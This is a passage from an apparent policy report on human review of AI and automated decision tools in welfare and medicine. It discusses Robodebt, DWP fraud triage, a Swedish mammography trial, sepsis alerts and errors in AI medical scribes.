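A clinic could move the fourth step to A3 for a few low-risk drugs once it had good evidence from its own patients. Nothing in the table justifies A4, and Liu and Liu stress that greater autonomy is optional.

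The scale comes from medicine, but it carries over to a council that allocates subsidised homes.

| Step | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing documents | A3 | Easy to correct, provided no one loses their place by not replying |
| Copy income and household size from documents | A2 | An officer can check them against the originals |
| Apply the income and residence limits | A3 for a pass, A2 for a fail | The rule settles the answer, but a fail ends the application |
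| Assess medical or safety needs | A0 | The rule leaves wide room for judgement |
| Order the waiting list by the agreed points | A3 | Only arithmetic remains |
| Offer a particular home | A2 | Hard to undo after another family moves in |
| Refuse the application on discretionary grounds | A1 | Severe, and the applicant may not appeal |

The council will probably be most tempted to automate the assessment of needs, because it takes officers the longest. Suppose a mother in a damp flat encloses a hospital letter about her son's asthma, which mentions three emergency admissions that winter. A tool summarises the letter as "child has asthma" and suggests ordinary priority. An officer who read the letter would probably raise the family's priority, but the summary gives officers no reason to open it. At A0 the tool can still find and display the letter.

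### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated a judgement of this kind, with terrible results. It used fixed rules instead of a learned model, so it wasn't strictly an AI tool, but an agency buying an AI tool can make the same mistake.

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office had only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. For years the Department of Human Services treated a mismatch between the two as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, according to the Royal Commission's July 2023 report, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the mismatch, required the employer to give details of the payments. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

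Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, the recipient had to explain the mismatch. If people didn't respond, or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread the income evenly over the period and raised a debt wherever the average was too high for the benefit they had received. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight for six months.

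After the full launch in September 2016, the department went from conducting 20,000 reviews a year to sending 20,000 notices a week. It left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Its pilots had shown that only about 40% of recipients made contact. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online scheme, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging. *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, published by Mortgage Business, reports that the scheme eventually raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In 2020 the government reduced all debts based on averaging to zero.

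Putting an official back to approve each debt would not have fixed this, because the department had removed the step that earlier protected people, in which an officer found out what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when a recipient didn't respond. LSJ, an Australian legal journal, quotes the objection that no one can be satisfied about what a person earned in a past fortnight by averaging a year's income.

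A list of steps might have exposed the gap, but only if the people approving the scheme had seen the list. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues who were preparing that proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017.

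### When review adds errors

Even a conscientious reviewer sometimes overrules a correct output. For yes-or-no decisions, the combined effect of these mistakes and the reviewer's corrections is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the tool's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overrules.

A share *a* of all cases start out wrong, and the reviewer leaves 1 − *h* of those wrong. The other 1 − *a* start out right, and the reviewer turns *f* of those into errors. The error rate of the tool and the reviewer together is therefore

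*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

In 10,000 cases, a tool with a 5% error rate makes 500 errors. A reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs would correct 200 of those errors and spoil 190 of the 9,500 correct outputs. That would leave 490 errors, or 4.9%, only ten fewer than without review. If the tool's error rate were 1%, the same reviewer would correct 40 of its 100 errors and spoil 198 of the 9,900 correct outputs. The total would rise to 258 errors, or about 2.6%, more than double the rate without review.

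Review reduces errors only if *ah* is greater than (1 − *a*)*f*, or equivalently if the tool's error rate, *a*, is greater than *f*/(*f* + *h*). For this reviewer the threshold is about 4.8%. As a tool improves, its reviewer must improve too, mainly by wrongly changing fewer correct outputs. With the 1% tool, doubling the share of errors caught, *h*, to 80% still leaves a combined error rate of 2.2%. Cutting the share of correct outputs wrongly changed, *f*, from 2% to 0.5% instead lowers the combined rate to 1.1%.

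In Utah's figures, Doctronic's tool is wrong in 3% of cases if the doctors were right in every disagreement. By the same calculation, this imaginary reviewer would raise the error rate to 3.7%. Real doctors may do better or worse, so a deployer has to measure *h* and *f* in its own workplace.

The formula gives every error the same weight, but errors are rarely equally bad. Suppose officers review only refusals, and 1% of 10,000 refusals are wrong. The officers approve 40 people who were entitled to the benefit and 198 who weren't. The number of errors rises, but the review is still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about five times as bad as a wrongful approval. Many people would say it is when the benefit is a family's only income.

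The formula also treats *h* and *f* as constants. A reviewer who sees one error in a hundred cases may stop looking for errors, so *h* may fall as the tool improves. An average can hide a group for whom the tool is wrong far more often. In decisions with several possible answers, such as rating urgency from 1 to 5, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another. The formula also leaves out costs, delays, cases that never reach the reviewer, and the benefit when a reviewer notices a pattern that lets the supplier fix the tool. It covers only one of the four purposes of a human role, catching errors.

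### What the studies found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

Whether combining people with AI improved results depended on which did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, adding a person made results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. In one of the experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that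 people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

This work is partly out of date because AI has improved much since mid-2023 and now outperforms people in more tasks. If the pattern still holds, that weakens the case for routine review. But in more than 95% of the combinations studied, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The evidence against having a person check everything is therefore much stronger than the evidence against dividing the work.

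Later clinical reviews report broadly similar results. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues' 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using language models did not always outperform the models alone.

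*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies up to October 2025, of which 121 (86%) reported positive results. Strong and colleagues warn against reading this as an estimate of effectiveness, because "positive" could mean greater accuracy, faster work or just that staff liked the tool. Of the 140 studies, 88 were about diagnosis, 26 about treatment decisions, and 11 about administration and documentation. Four of the 26 treatment studies measured what happened to patients.

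These studies usually compare clinicians with and without AI, which shows whether the tool helps the clinician. A deployer needs to know whether a clinician improves on the tool's own results. To find that out, researchers also have to test the tool alone, which only 36 of the 67 comparative studies of diagnosis did. A hospital therefore can't use the 86% to justify having a doctor review every output.

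In an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure of accuracy, yet giving them its output did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes letting AI read the cases in which it is confident and giving the rest to clinicians. A Swedish breast-screening trial divided the work in a similar way.

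The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from groups that include both. Zöller and colleagues combined doctors' diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases with those of several language models, and the mixed groups were the most accurate. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, people and AI made different mistakes, so each could compensate for the other. But the study didn't involve live patients, and combining independent opinions is quite different from asking one tired doctor to approve an answer already on the screen.

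### Medicine without a doctor on every case

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that medicine relies far too heavily on individual clinicians to check that AI tools are safe. His starting point is that regulators and hospitals each check some of a tool's safety and leave much of the rest to clinicians. Many clinicians lack the time or training for this, and they often fail to spot flawed tools even when they get explanations.

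Price's other argument, about access, would hold even if reviewers were excellent. A tool that does an ophthalmologist's work could help a town without one. But if the tool may run only when an ophthalmologist checks its answers, the town gets nothing, as Price told Michigan Law. In the long run, Price wants regulators to test tools with minimal clinical oversight and experts to audit random samples of their output. Until then, hospitals should give clinicians a clear and limited role, and the training and support to perform it.

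A stronger version appeared in *JAMA* in August 2026, where Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor is likely to make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their evidence. OpenAI's o3 model listed the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, as Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge, but one randomised trial involved real patients with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for those receiving standard care. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in AI, since Vinod Khosla invests in OpenAI and Neal Khosla runs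 an AI health company.

Price's own examples suggest a reason to keep the doctor until somebody else has tested the tool. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes a pneumonia tool that did well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. Poorly funded hospitals, which would gain most from working without specialists, are also the least able to test for such failures. Removing the doctor before that testing is done would replace a weak safeguard with none. Audits are limited too, because a random sample can expose a pattern of errors but will miss most of the patients harmed by them.

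Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose an intermediate option in which AI acts alone on cases that meet defined criteria and supports a clinician on the others. Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023), in *How AI can Learn from the Law*, propose another, in which human experts are brought in only on appeal. This saves a lot of expert time but doesn't help a patient who never learns that the answer was wrong.

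Price's argument is most convincing where no specialist is available, the hospital has tested the tool on its own patients, and a later measurement will reveal a mistake. Insulin dosing meets the last condition well. The argument is much weaker for withholding treatment, since a patient who is sent home may never find out what the tool missed.

### When checking means doing the work again

Relins and Birks make another argument against case-by-case review, this one about general-purpose AI, meaning models that take instructions in ordinary language and will attempt almost any task. They argue that with a tool built for one task, the software and the official do different jobs. The software produces a score with a known error rate, and the official adds context the software lacks. A general-purpose model instead writes the analysis the official would have written. To find a mistake in it,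 the official has to know the right analysis already or work it out from the evidence. Working it out uses up the time the tool was supposed to save, so Relins and Birks call the promise of both full productivity and full oversight incoherent.

The problem gets worse with AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people asked to approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Unlike Relins and Birks, they think developers and deployers can do a lot about it by designing the work around what overseers can take in.

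Checking an answer sometimes takes much less work than producing it, so the incoherence charge is too strong as a general claim. If a model extracts an income figure from forty pages and links it to the payslip, an officer can confirm it in seconds. A deployer can also restrict a general-purpose model to a yes-or-no question and measure its error rate on that step using old cases with known answers. Relins and Birks would still class such a system as general-purpose, and they are right that a new version of the model would need testing again. Their advice to prefer a purpose-built tool where one will do the job still seems sensible.

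Their argument is hardest to rebut for summaries and assessments. In the housing case, every sentence in the summary was true, and the officer could have quickly confirmed "child has asthma". But only someone who had read the hospital letter could have known that the summary omitted the three admissions. For a step like that, the council has to pay for the reading time and accept a smaller saving.

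## Triage and case selection

Hospitals and agencies increasingly use AI tools to choose which cases a person opens and in what order, so that staff spend their time on the cases that matter most. A council might use one to select which hospital letters its officers read, for example. The tool doesn't approve or refuse anything, but for a case at the bottom of the list, its ranking can matter more than the formal decision.

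### From data to queue

Since May 2022, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a triage tool on requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments for new claimants who can't wait for their first regular one (National Audit Office, *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, 2025). The tool was trained on past claims to find patterns that tend to go with fraud. It gives each new request a score, which is the estimated probability that the request contains fraud or error. If the score is above a threshold, a caseworker reviews all the relevant information and decides whether to pay. The claimant gets no money until then, and the median delay is one day.

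The threshold depends largely on how many cases staff can handle. For example, an urgent-care service might hear from 1,000 patients a day, 50 of whom need to be seen urgently. If its nurses can call 200 people back quickly, the service would set the threshold at the score that flags 200.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 155 | 200 |
| Ranked low | 5 | 795 | 800 |

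This tool looks very good to the nurses because more than one in five of the patients they call is urgent, compared with one in twenty if they called at random. But they never encounter the five urgent patients in the bottom row. A lower threshold would catch some of them, but it would require more calls than the nurses can make.

### Cases that nobody opens

In large programmes, staff can examine only a tiny share of cases themselves. The US agency that runs the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid uses about 250 AI models and 500 staff to help review 4 to 5 million claims a day, according to *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (Sidhu and Merluzzi, 2026). That is at least 8,000 claims per employee per day.

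A low rank can harm someone when the queue is for help. In a fraud check, the burden falls on the flagged person, who has to find documents and wait, while the low-ranked person is left alone. DWP has another model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* reports the department's estimate that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears. A parent whose case the model wrongly ranks low misses out on that help and never receives a refusal they could appeal.

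A tool that only orders the queue seems safer when staff can keep up, because every case eventually gets a turn. If they can't, some cases will never be handled, even though nobody has rejected them. Suppose an office receives 100 cases a day, can handle 60 and always takes the highest scores first. The 40 cases left over today will wait behind tomorrow's top 60, and then behind the next day's.

Low-ranked cases can also be missing from the evidence used to improve the tool. DWP feeds the results of its reviews back into the advances model. If caseworkers reviewed only flagged requests, those results would cover only the kinds of request the model already scored as risky, and a new type of fraud could keep scoring low for years. DWP reduces this problem by sending caseworkers a control group of other requests along with the flagged ones. It also removes the scores so that caseworkers can't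 tell the two groups apart, which helps reduce automation bias.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on triage comes from a trial in which a person still read the low-ranked cases. Two radiologists normally read every scan in Swedish breast screening, and researchers tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need both. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

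*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The tool gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The tool also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, and radiologists were supposed to display these marks only at the end of their reading. Radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

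The table combines their results with those from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). That study followed the women for two years to find the cancers that screening had missed, called interval cancers because they are found between one screening and the next.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
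|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference is less certain, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and they did.

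This design redistributed human effort and reduced the average number of readings per woman from about 2.1 to 1.2, but even the scans with the lowest scores still had a human reader. The 342 women whose scans the software failed to process got the standard double reading. Radiologists also often disagreed with the tool. It labelled 1.2% of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women. Recalling the whole group would have brought back about 400 more women for tests.

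The trial can't show how much of the gain came from triage, because the same tool also marked suspicious areas. The single readers weren't independent of the tool either, because they could see its risk score. The researchers intended the score to make them more cautious about recalling low-scoring women and more alert with high-scoring ones. DWP hides its scores to prevent this kind of influence. Both choices are defensible, but a radiologist who knows a scan's score is a weaker check on the tool than one who doesn't. The results also come from one AI product and a screening programme that recalls few women, with mostly very experienced radiologists.

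A programme could go further and leave the low-scoring scans unread. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimated the effect using old scans, including those of 1,254 women with breast cancer. Skipping scans that scored 1 to 5 would have left 54% of the sample unread and missed 15 (1.6%) of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found. Another 74 cancers in the skipped group were interval cancers, but those shouldn't count against this approach, because radiologists had missed them anyway.

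A programme short of radiologists might reasonably accept a loss of 1.6%. Some evidence even supports using AI with no reader at all. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 93% to 104%). But a programme that stopped reading low-scoring scans would have much more trouble noticing if the tool got worse, for example after a change of X-ray equipment, because the missed cancers would surface one at a time, months or years later.

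### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can develop too fast for a patient to wait in a queue, so many hospitals use tools that continuously score each patient's risk from vital signs and test results and send an alert when the score crosses a threshold.

Most of these alerts are likely to be false, even with a good tool, because sepsis is uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of five emergency departments that confirmed sepsis in 1,233 of more than 56,000 visits, about 2.2%. Suppose a tool catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. In 1,000 visits it would send about 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so about one alert in six would be correct.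 Staff who have just answered five false alarms have some reason to respond slowly to the next one. Because of this alert fatigue, a patient the tool correctly flagged can still end up waiting.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest setting the alert threshold more carefully, sending urgent and less urgent alerts in different ways, and suppressing alerts about patients whom staff are already resuscitating. Better models also help. One tool in Singapore that used doctors' notes as well as structured data increased early detection by 32% and reduced false positives by up to 17%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms too, but it leaves more real cases unflagged. A hospital that measures only how many alerts its staff ignore could therefore think it had solved the problem when it was missing more real cases.

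Another approach is to send alerts to someone other than the bedside doctor. With Sepsis Watch, a rapid response nurse reviews the tool's output and contacts the treating team if necessary, so the doctor isn't interrupted by every alert. Nguyen and colleagues report on five emergency departments that combined automated monitoring with nurses who guided care and specialists available by video or phone. Patients got antibiotics sooner, and the share of sepsis patients who received every step of a standard treatment bundle on time rose from 68.4% to 78.3%.

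These results are encouraging but weaker than the Swedish ones. The five-department study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning patients, and it can't separate the tool's effect from that of the extra nurses and specialists. It also measured whether staff completed the bundle, and researchers still disagree about how much some of the required steps help patients. The extra staff may well have mattered more than the model. If so, a hospital that bought only the software would get little of the benefit.

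### Choosing which benefit claims to review

DWP's Targeted Case Review programme is much larger than its checks on advances. Agents review existing Universal Credit claims to find wrong payments. They ask claimants for evidence, interview them and report the outcome. Until now, DWP has selected most of the claims using rules based on data analysis, and some at random. In 2026 the department confirmed that it was testing an AI tool to select claims, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* reports.

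DWP says its staff will always decide what happens in the selected cases, including whether to change a payment or close a claim. A contractor's agents carry out many of the reviews, but they must pass any entitlement decision to DWP staff.

Claimants learn much less about why DWP selected them. The department keeps some of the model's criteria confidential, arguing that disclosing them would help people cheat. A minister told Parliament that DWP informs claimants when it may have made an automated decision in their case and explains how to ask for a human review (Western, 2026, *Social Security Benefits*). That assurance probably doesn't cover selection, since DWP says the tool helps staff prioritise and doesn't make decisions.

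Being selected for review can itself burden claimants, however. They get 14 days to produce evidence, which can mean searching for documents from years ago, and they risk losing the benefit if they fail. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* attributes these criticisms to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, which also found that claimants often don't understand why they are being reviewed. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been reviewed, and question whether the process can remain fair as the programme grows. The interviews can identify problems, but there are too few to estimate how common those problems are.

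The Lab's best-known criticism is that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. This matches the Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) own count. Its *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that agents found something wrong in 243,600 of 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025, so more than 900,000 found nothing wrong. The 21% includes cases where DWP was underpaying the claimant, so some reviews may have got claimants more money.

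The 21% figure predates the trial, so it doesn't measure the new AI tool's performance. It also isn't enough to tell whether DWP selected claims well. If random reviews found errors in 7% of claims, selection would have tripled the rate, but if they found errors in 20%, it would have made little difference. DWP already reviews some claims at random, so it could publish the comparison. The share of reviews that found an error also fell each year, from 32% to 24% to 20%, while the programme grew almost fortyfold. That would make sense if DWP started with the most suspicious claims and then moved down the ranking, though newer, less experienced agents could also be part of the reason.

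For advances, DWP has compared the model with a random control group and found it about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk. The department can't say what the model cost, but the total gain was small. Over three years the model saved an estimated £4.4 million, and staff rejected about 7,000 requests it had flagged, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* In 2024–25 alone, DWP paid out 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, according to the department's *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

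Those checks fell unevenly on claimants. In 2024–25 the model referred too many requests from people aged 45 and over and from non-UK nationals, relative to the fraud that caseworkers then confirmed. DWP still paid legitimate requests, but these claimants more often had to find extra evidence first. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* covers an earlier internal analysis that also found statistically significant disparities by disability and marital status. The newer assessment couldn't test for those disparities because too few claimants had answered DWP's optional equality questions. Amsterdam's Smart Check had a similar problem. In all these cases a human made the final decision, but this didn't change who had to go through the review.

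### People the tool never ranks

People can also be overlooked because a selection system fails to identify them, even if it doesn't rank them low. During the pandemic, Togo's Novissi programme used AI to choose who should get emergency cash payments. Satellite images helped to identify the poorer districts, and mobile phone records helped to predict which subscribers there were poor. Devpolicy Blog's *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (2026) reports that in the rural programme this approach missed 53% of poor people, compared with 67% when the selection used geography alone.

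That is an improvement for a government that had to act quickly with poor data. But 15% of people lived in households without a phone. They had no score because they had no phone records, so a more accurate model would not have helped them.

The result may not carry over to places with better data. In Bangladesh, using phone records to select households identified 32% of the poorest, while a survey of things like housing and possessions identified 52%. The phone method was cheaper, which matters if a government has to screen millions of people. In either country, an agency that wants to know whom its tool misses has to check people who aren't on the tool's list, for example by visiting randomly chosen homes.

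### What a designer can do about low-ranked cases

**Random checks** are the only one of the usual remedies that reveals how often the tool is wrong about the cases it ranks low. They take patience. Suppose the urgent-care service has a nurse call 40 of its 800 low-ranked patients each day, chosen at random. Five of the 800 are urgent, so the expected number of urgent patients in the sample is

40 × 5 ÷ 800 = 0.25

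On about three days out of four, the nurse will find nobody the tool missed. A manager who looked at only one week might well conclude that the tool never misses anyone and cancel the calls.

Over 20 days the nurse would make 800 calls and find about five urgent patients. That result is consistent with anywhere from 2 to 12 missed patients a day. After 100 days and about 25 urgent patients, the range narrows to between 3 and 7. The service can narrow the range sooner by checking more patients whose scores are just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall rate.

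These calls measure the problem but barely reduce it. Over 20 days, the tool ranks 100 urgent patients low and the nurse reaches five of them, so the other 95 depend on other safeguards.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has specially trained staff, independent of the normal process, review a random sample of claims for the main benefits each year. They also look for underpayment, so that DWP can estimate how much claimants are missing out on, according to its *Background information and methodology note*. DWP has no such formal programme for advances, so it can only estimate that fraud in them was between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of the department's letter to MPs.

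**Letting staff move a case up** can help a particular patient on the same day. In the Swedish trial, 169 women in the AI group were recalled because of symptoms they had reported, with no suspicious scan required. Similarly, a nurse who hears about jaw pain can move a man from triage level 4 to level 2. Staff can do this only if they have some contact with low-ranked people or see information that the tool lacks, so a caseworker who never opens a file has no reason to move it up.

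An AI tool can also have the power to add cases to a discussion but not remove them, as in ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each scan there, and AI acted as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a scan with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything. Nobody loses a human reader under this arrangement, but the radiologists save no time.

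**A time limit** keeps low-ranked cases from waiting indefinitely. For example, the service might have a nurse call every patient within four hours, whatever their score. The limit has to reflect how soon a delay could cause harm, since four hours is fine for a sprained wrist but far too long for a heart attack. There must also be enough staff to meet it. An office that receives 100 cases a day and can handle only 60 will break any limit it sets, and should hire people or narrow its task instead of adjusting the ranking.

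**Letting a tool queue cases but not reject them** keeps a bad score from becoming a refusal. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) applies this rule to advances. It applies a similar rule to the checks it started in October 2026, in which banks flag accounts that may break the rules on savings or time abroad. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* states that a flag doesn't indicate wrongdoing and may lead only to further enquiries.

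The rule protects people much less if their money stops while they wait. The UK tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for 23,794 parents in an automated anti-fraud drive. At least 17,048 of them turned out to be entitled to it, and just over 1,100 had been confirmed ineligible, according to Guardian figures in Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń*. One family lost the benefit after missing a flight because their child had a seizure at check-in. BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that DWP used to routinely suspend Universal Credit claims its AI had flagged while staff checked them, but stopped after complaints from claimants and politicians. For someone already receiving a benefit, the safer rule is to keep paying until a person has looked at the evidence.

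## Notes, summaries and letters written by AI

Officials and clinicians usually look at a written record before stopping a payment or changing a treatment, and AI tools now draft many of those records. Doctors use ambient scribes in consultations, and social workers use similar tools for visits and meetings. Other tools summarise old files or write replies to patients. The usual safeguard is for a clinician or official to read, correct and sign the draft.

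### One allergy, from conversation to decision

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 test consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, the doctor asked a patient with chest pain about allergies, and the answer was inaudible on the recording. One scribe's note listed a definite allergy to aspirin.

The consultation was a test, so nobody was harmed. But suppose the same error occurs in a real consultation and a busy doctor signs the note. A year later the patient has a heart attack, for which aspirin is a standard early treatment, and an emergency nurse sees the allergy and withholds the aspirin. She can't tell that the entry came from a gap in the audio, because it looks like every other allergy in the record. The first doctor may have heard the patient's answer, but he could have corrected the note only while he still remembered it.

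An error in an AI-written note, such as a false allergy, tends to spread once someone has signed the note. Fox and colleagues cite earlier research that found 54 to 78% duplication between successive notes in hospital records. A tool that later summarises the file or scores the patient's risk works only from the record, so it can repeat the error too.

The tool can make errors when it transcribes the conversation or when it turns the transcript into a note. The review *For the record* points out that transcription only has to be faithful to what people said, whereas writing the note takes judgement about what matters and what can safely be left out. The scribes in the test made many kinds of mistake.

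| Error | In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | The doctor prescribed Cetraben, a skin moisturiser | Cetirizine, an allergy tablet |
| Omission | The doctor said the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis | Advice, but no diagnosis |
| Invention | A telephone call, with no examination | Findings from a physical examination |
| Wrong speaker | The doctor asked if a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin | This doctor explained the risks |
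| Plan recorded as done | The patient still had to book a heart tracing | Heart tracing done in clinic today |
| Retraction ignored | The doctor suggested a thumb splint, then at once chose a wrist brace instead | Thumb splint applied |

Summaries of existing records can go wrong in similar ways. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary that attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening control of the disease. The doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. The summary had the dose right, but its invented reason would lead the next doctor to think the patient was getting worse.

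Patients are also finding mistakes in their real records. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a case that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, heard about. An MRI scan showed "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a nerve condition linked to multiple sclerosis, but an AI tool recorded that the patient had demyelination.

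Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 scribes are in use and that none is regulated as a medical device. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation doesn't count as a medical device as long as a clinician reviews the summary. The clinician's sign-off therefore takes the place of the checks that a regulated device would face, which puts a heavy burden on doctors who may already be tired.

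### How many notes contain errors

Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 177 of 565 notes, or 31% (confidence interval 27% to 36%). The AI scribes had no access to patient records, and some invented names, sexes and dates that a linked record might have supplied. Excluding those kinds of error, 25% of notes had at least one error.

Both figures depend heavily on the standard for counting an error. An AI model proposed thousands of possible errors, and a panel of models rejected every one it could defensibly refute, which was about nine in ten. One clinician then upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors, and another upheld 12 of 12. But the clinicians also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine, which suggests that 31% is an underestimate. When the researchers told one of the models to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, 97% of a sample of notes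 had at least one error.

The unit matters too. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues, whose clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found invented content in 1.47% of them. They judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. If inventions fell independently, a note of 25 sentences would contain at least one with probability

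1 − (1 − 0.0147)^25 ≈ 0.31

In practice, errors probably cluster in the same notes, which would lower that figure. Still, a supplier could truthfully advertise an error rate of 1.5% for a tool that puts something false into a large share of its notes.

Omissions are often more common than inventions. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 study in which two of 100 AI summaries contained inventions and 25 had omissions. In Canada, Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests, based on two simulated consultations, of 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for purchase. Nine invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed details about mental health, according to Crooks and Liars' *Doctors Are Using AI Notes That Sometimes Make Sh\*t Up* (2026).

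These findings do not prove that AI scribes write worse notes than doctors do. Fox and colleagues had no doctors' notes for comparison, but they cite a supplier's study that reported invented information in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits.

### Time, burnout and attention

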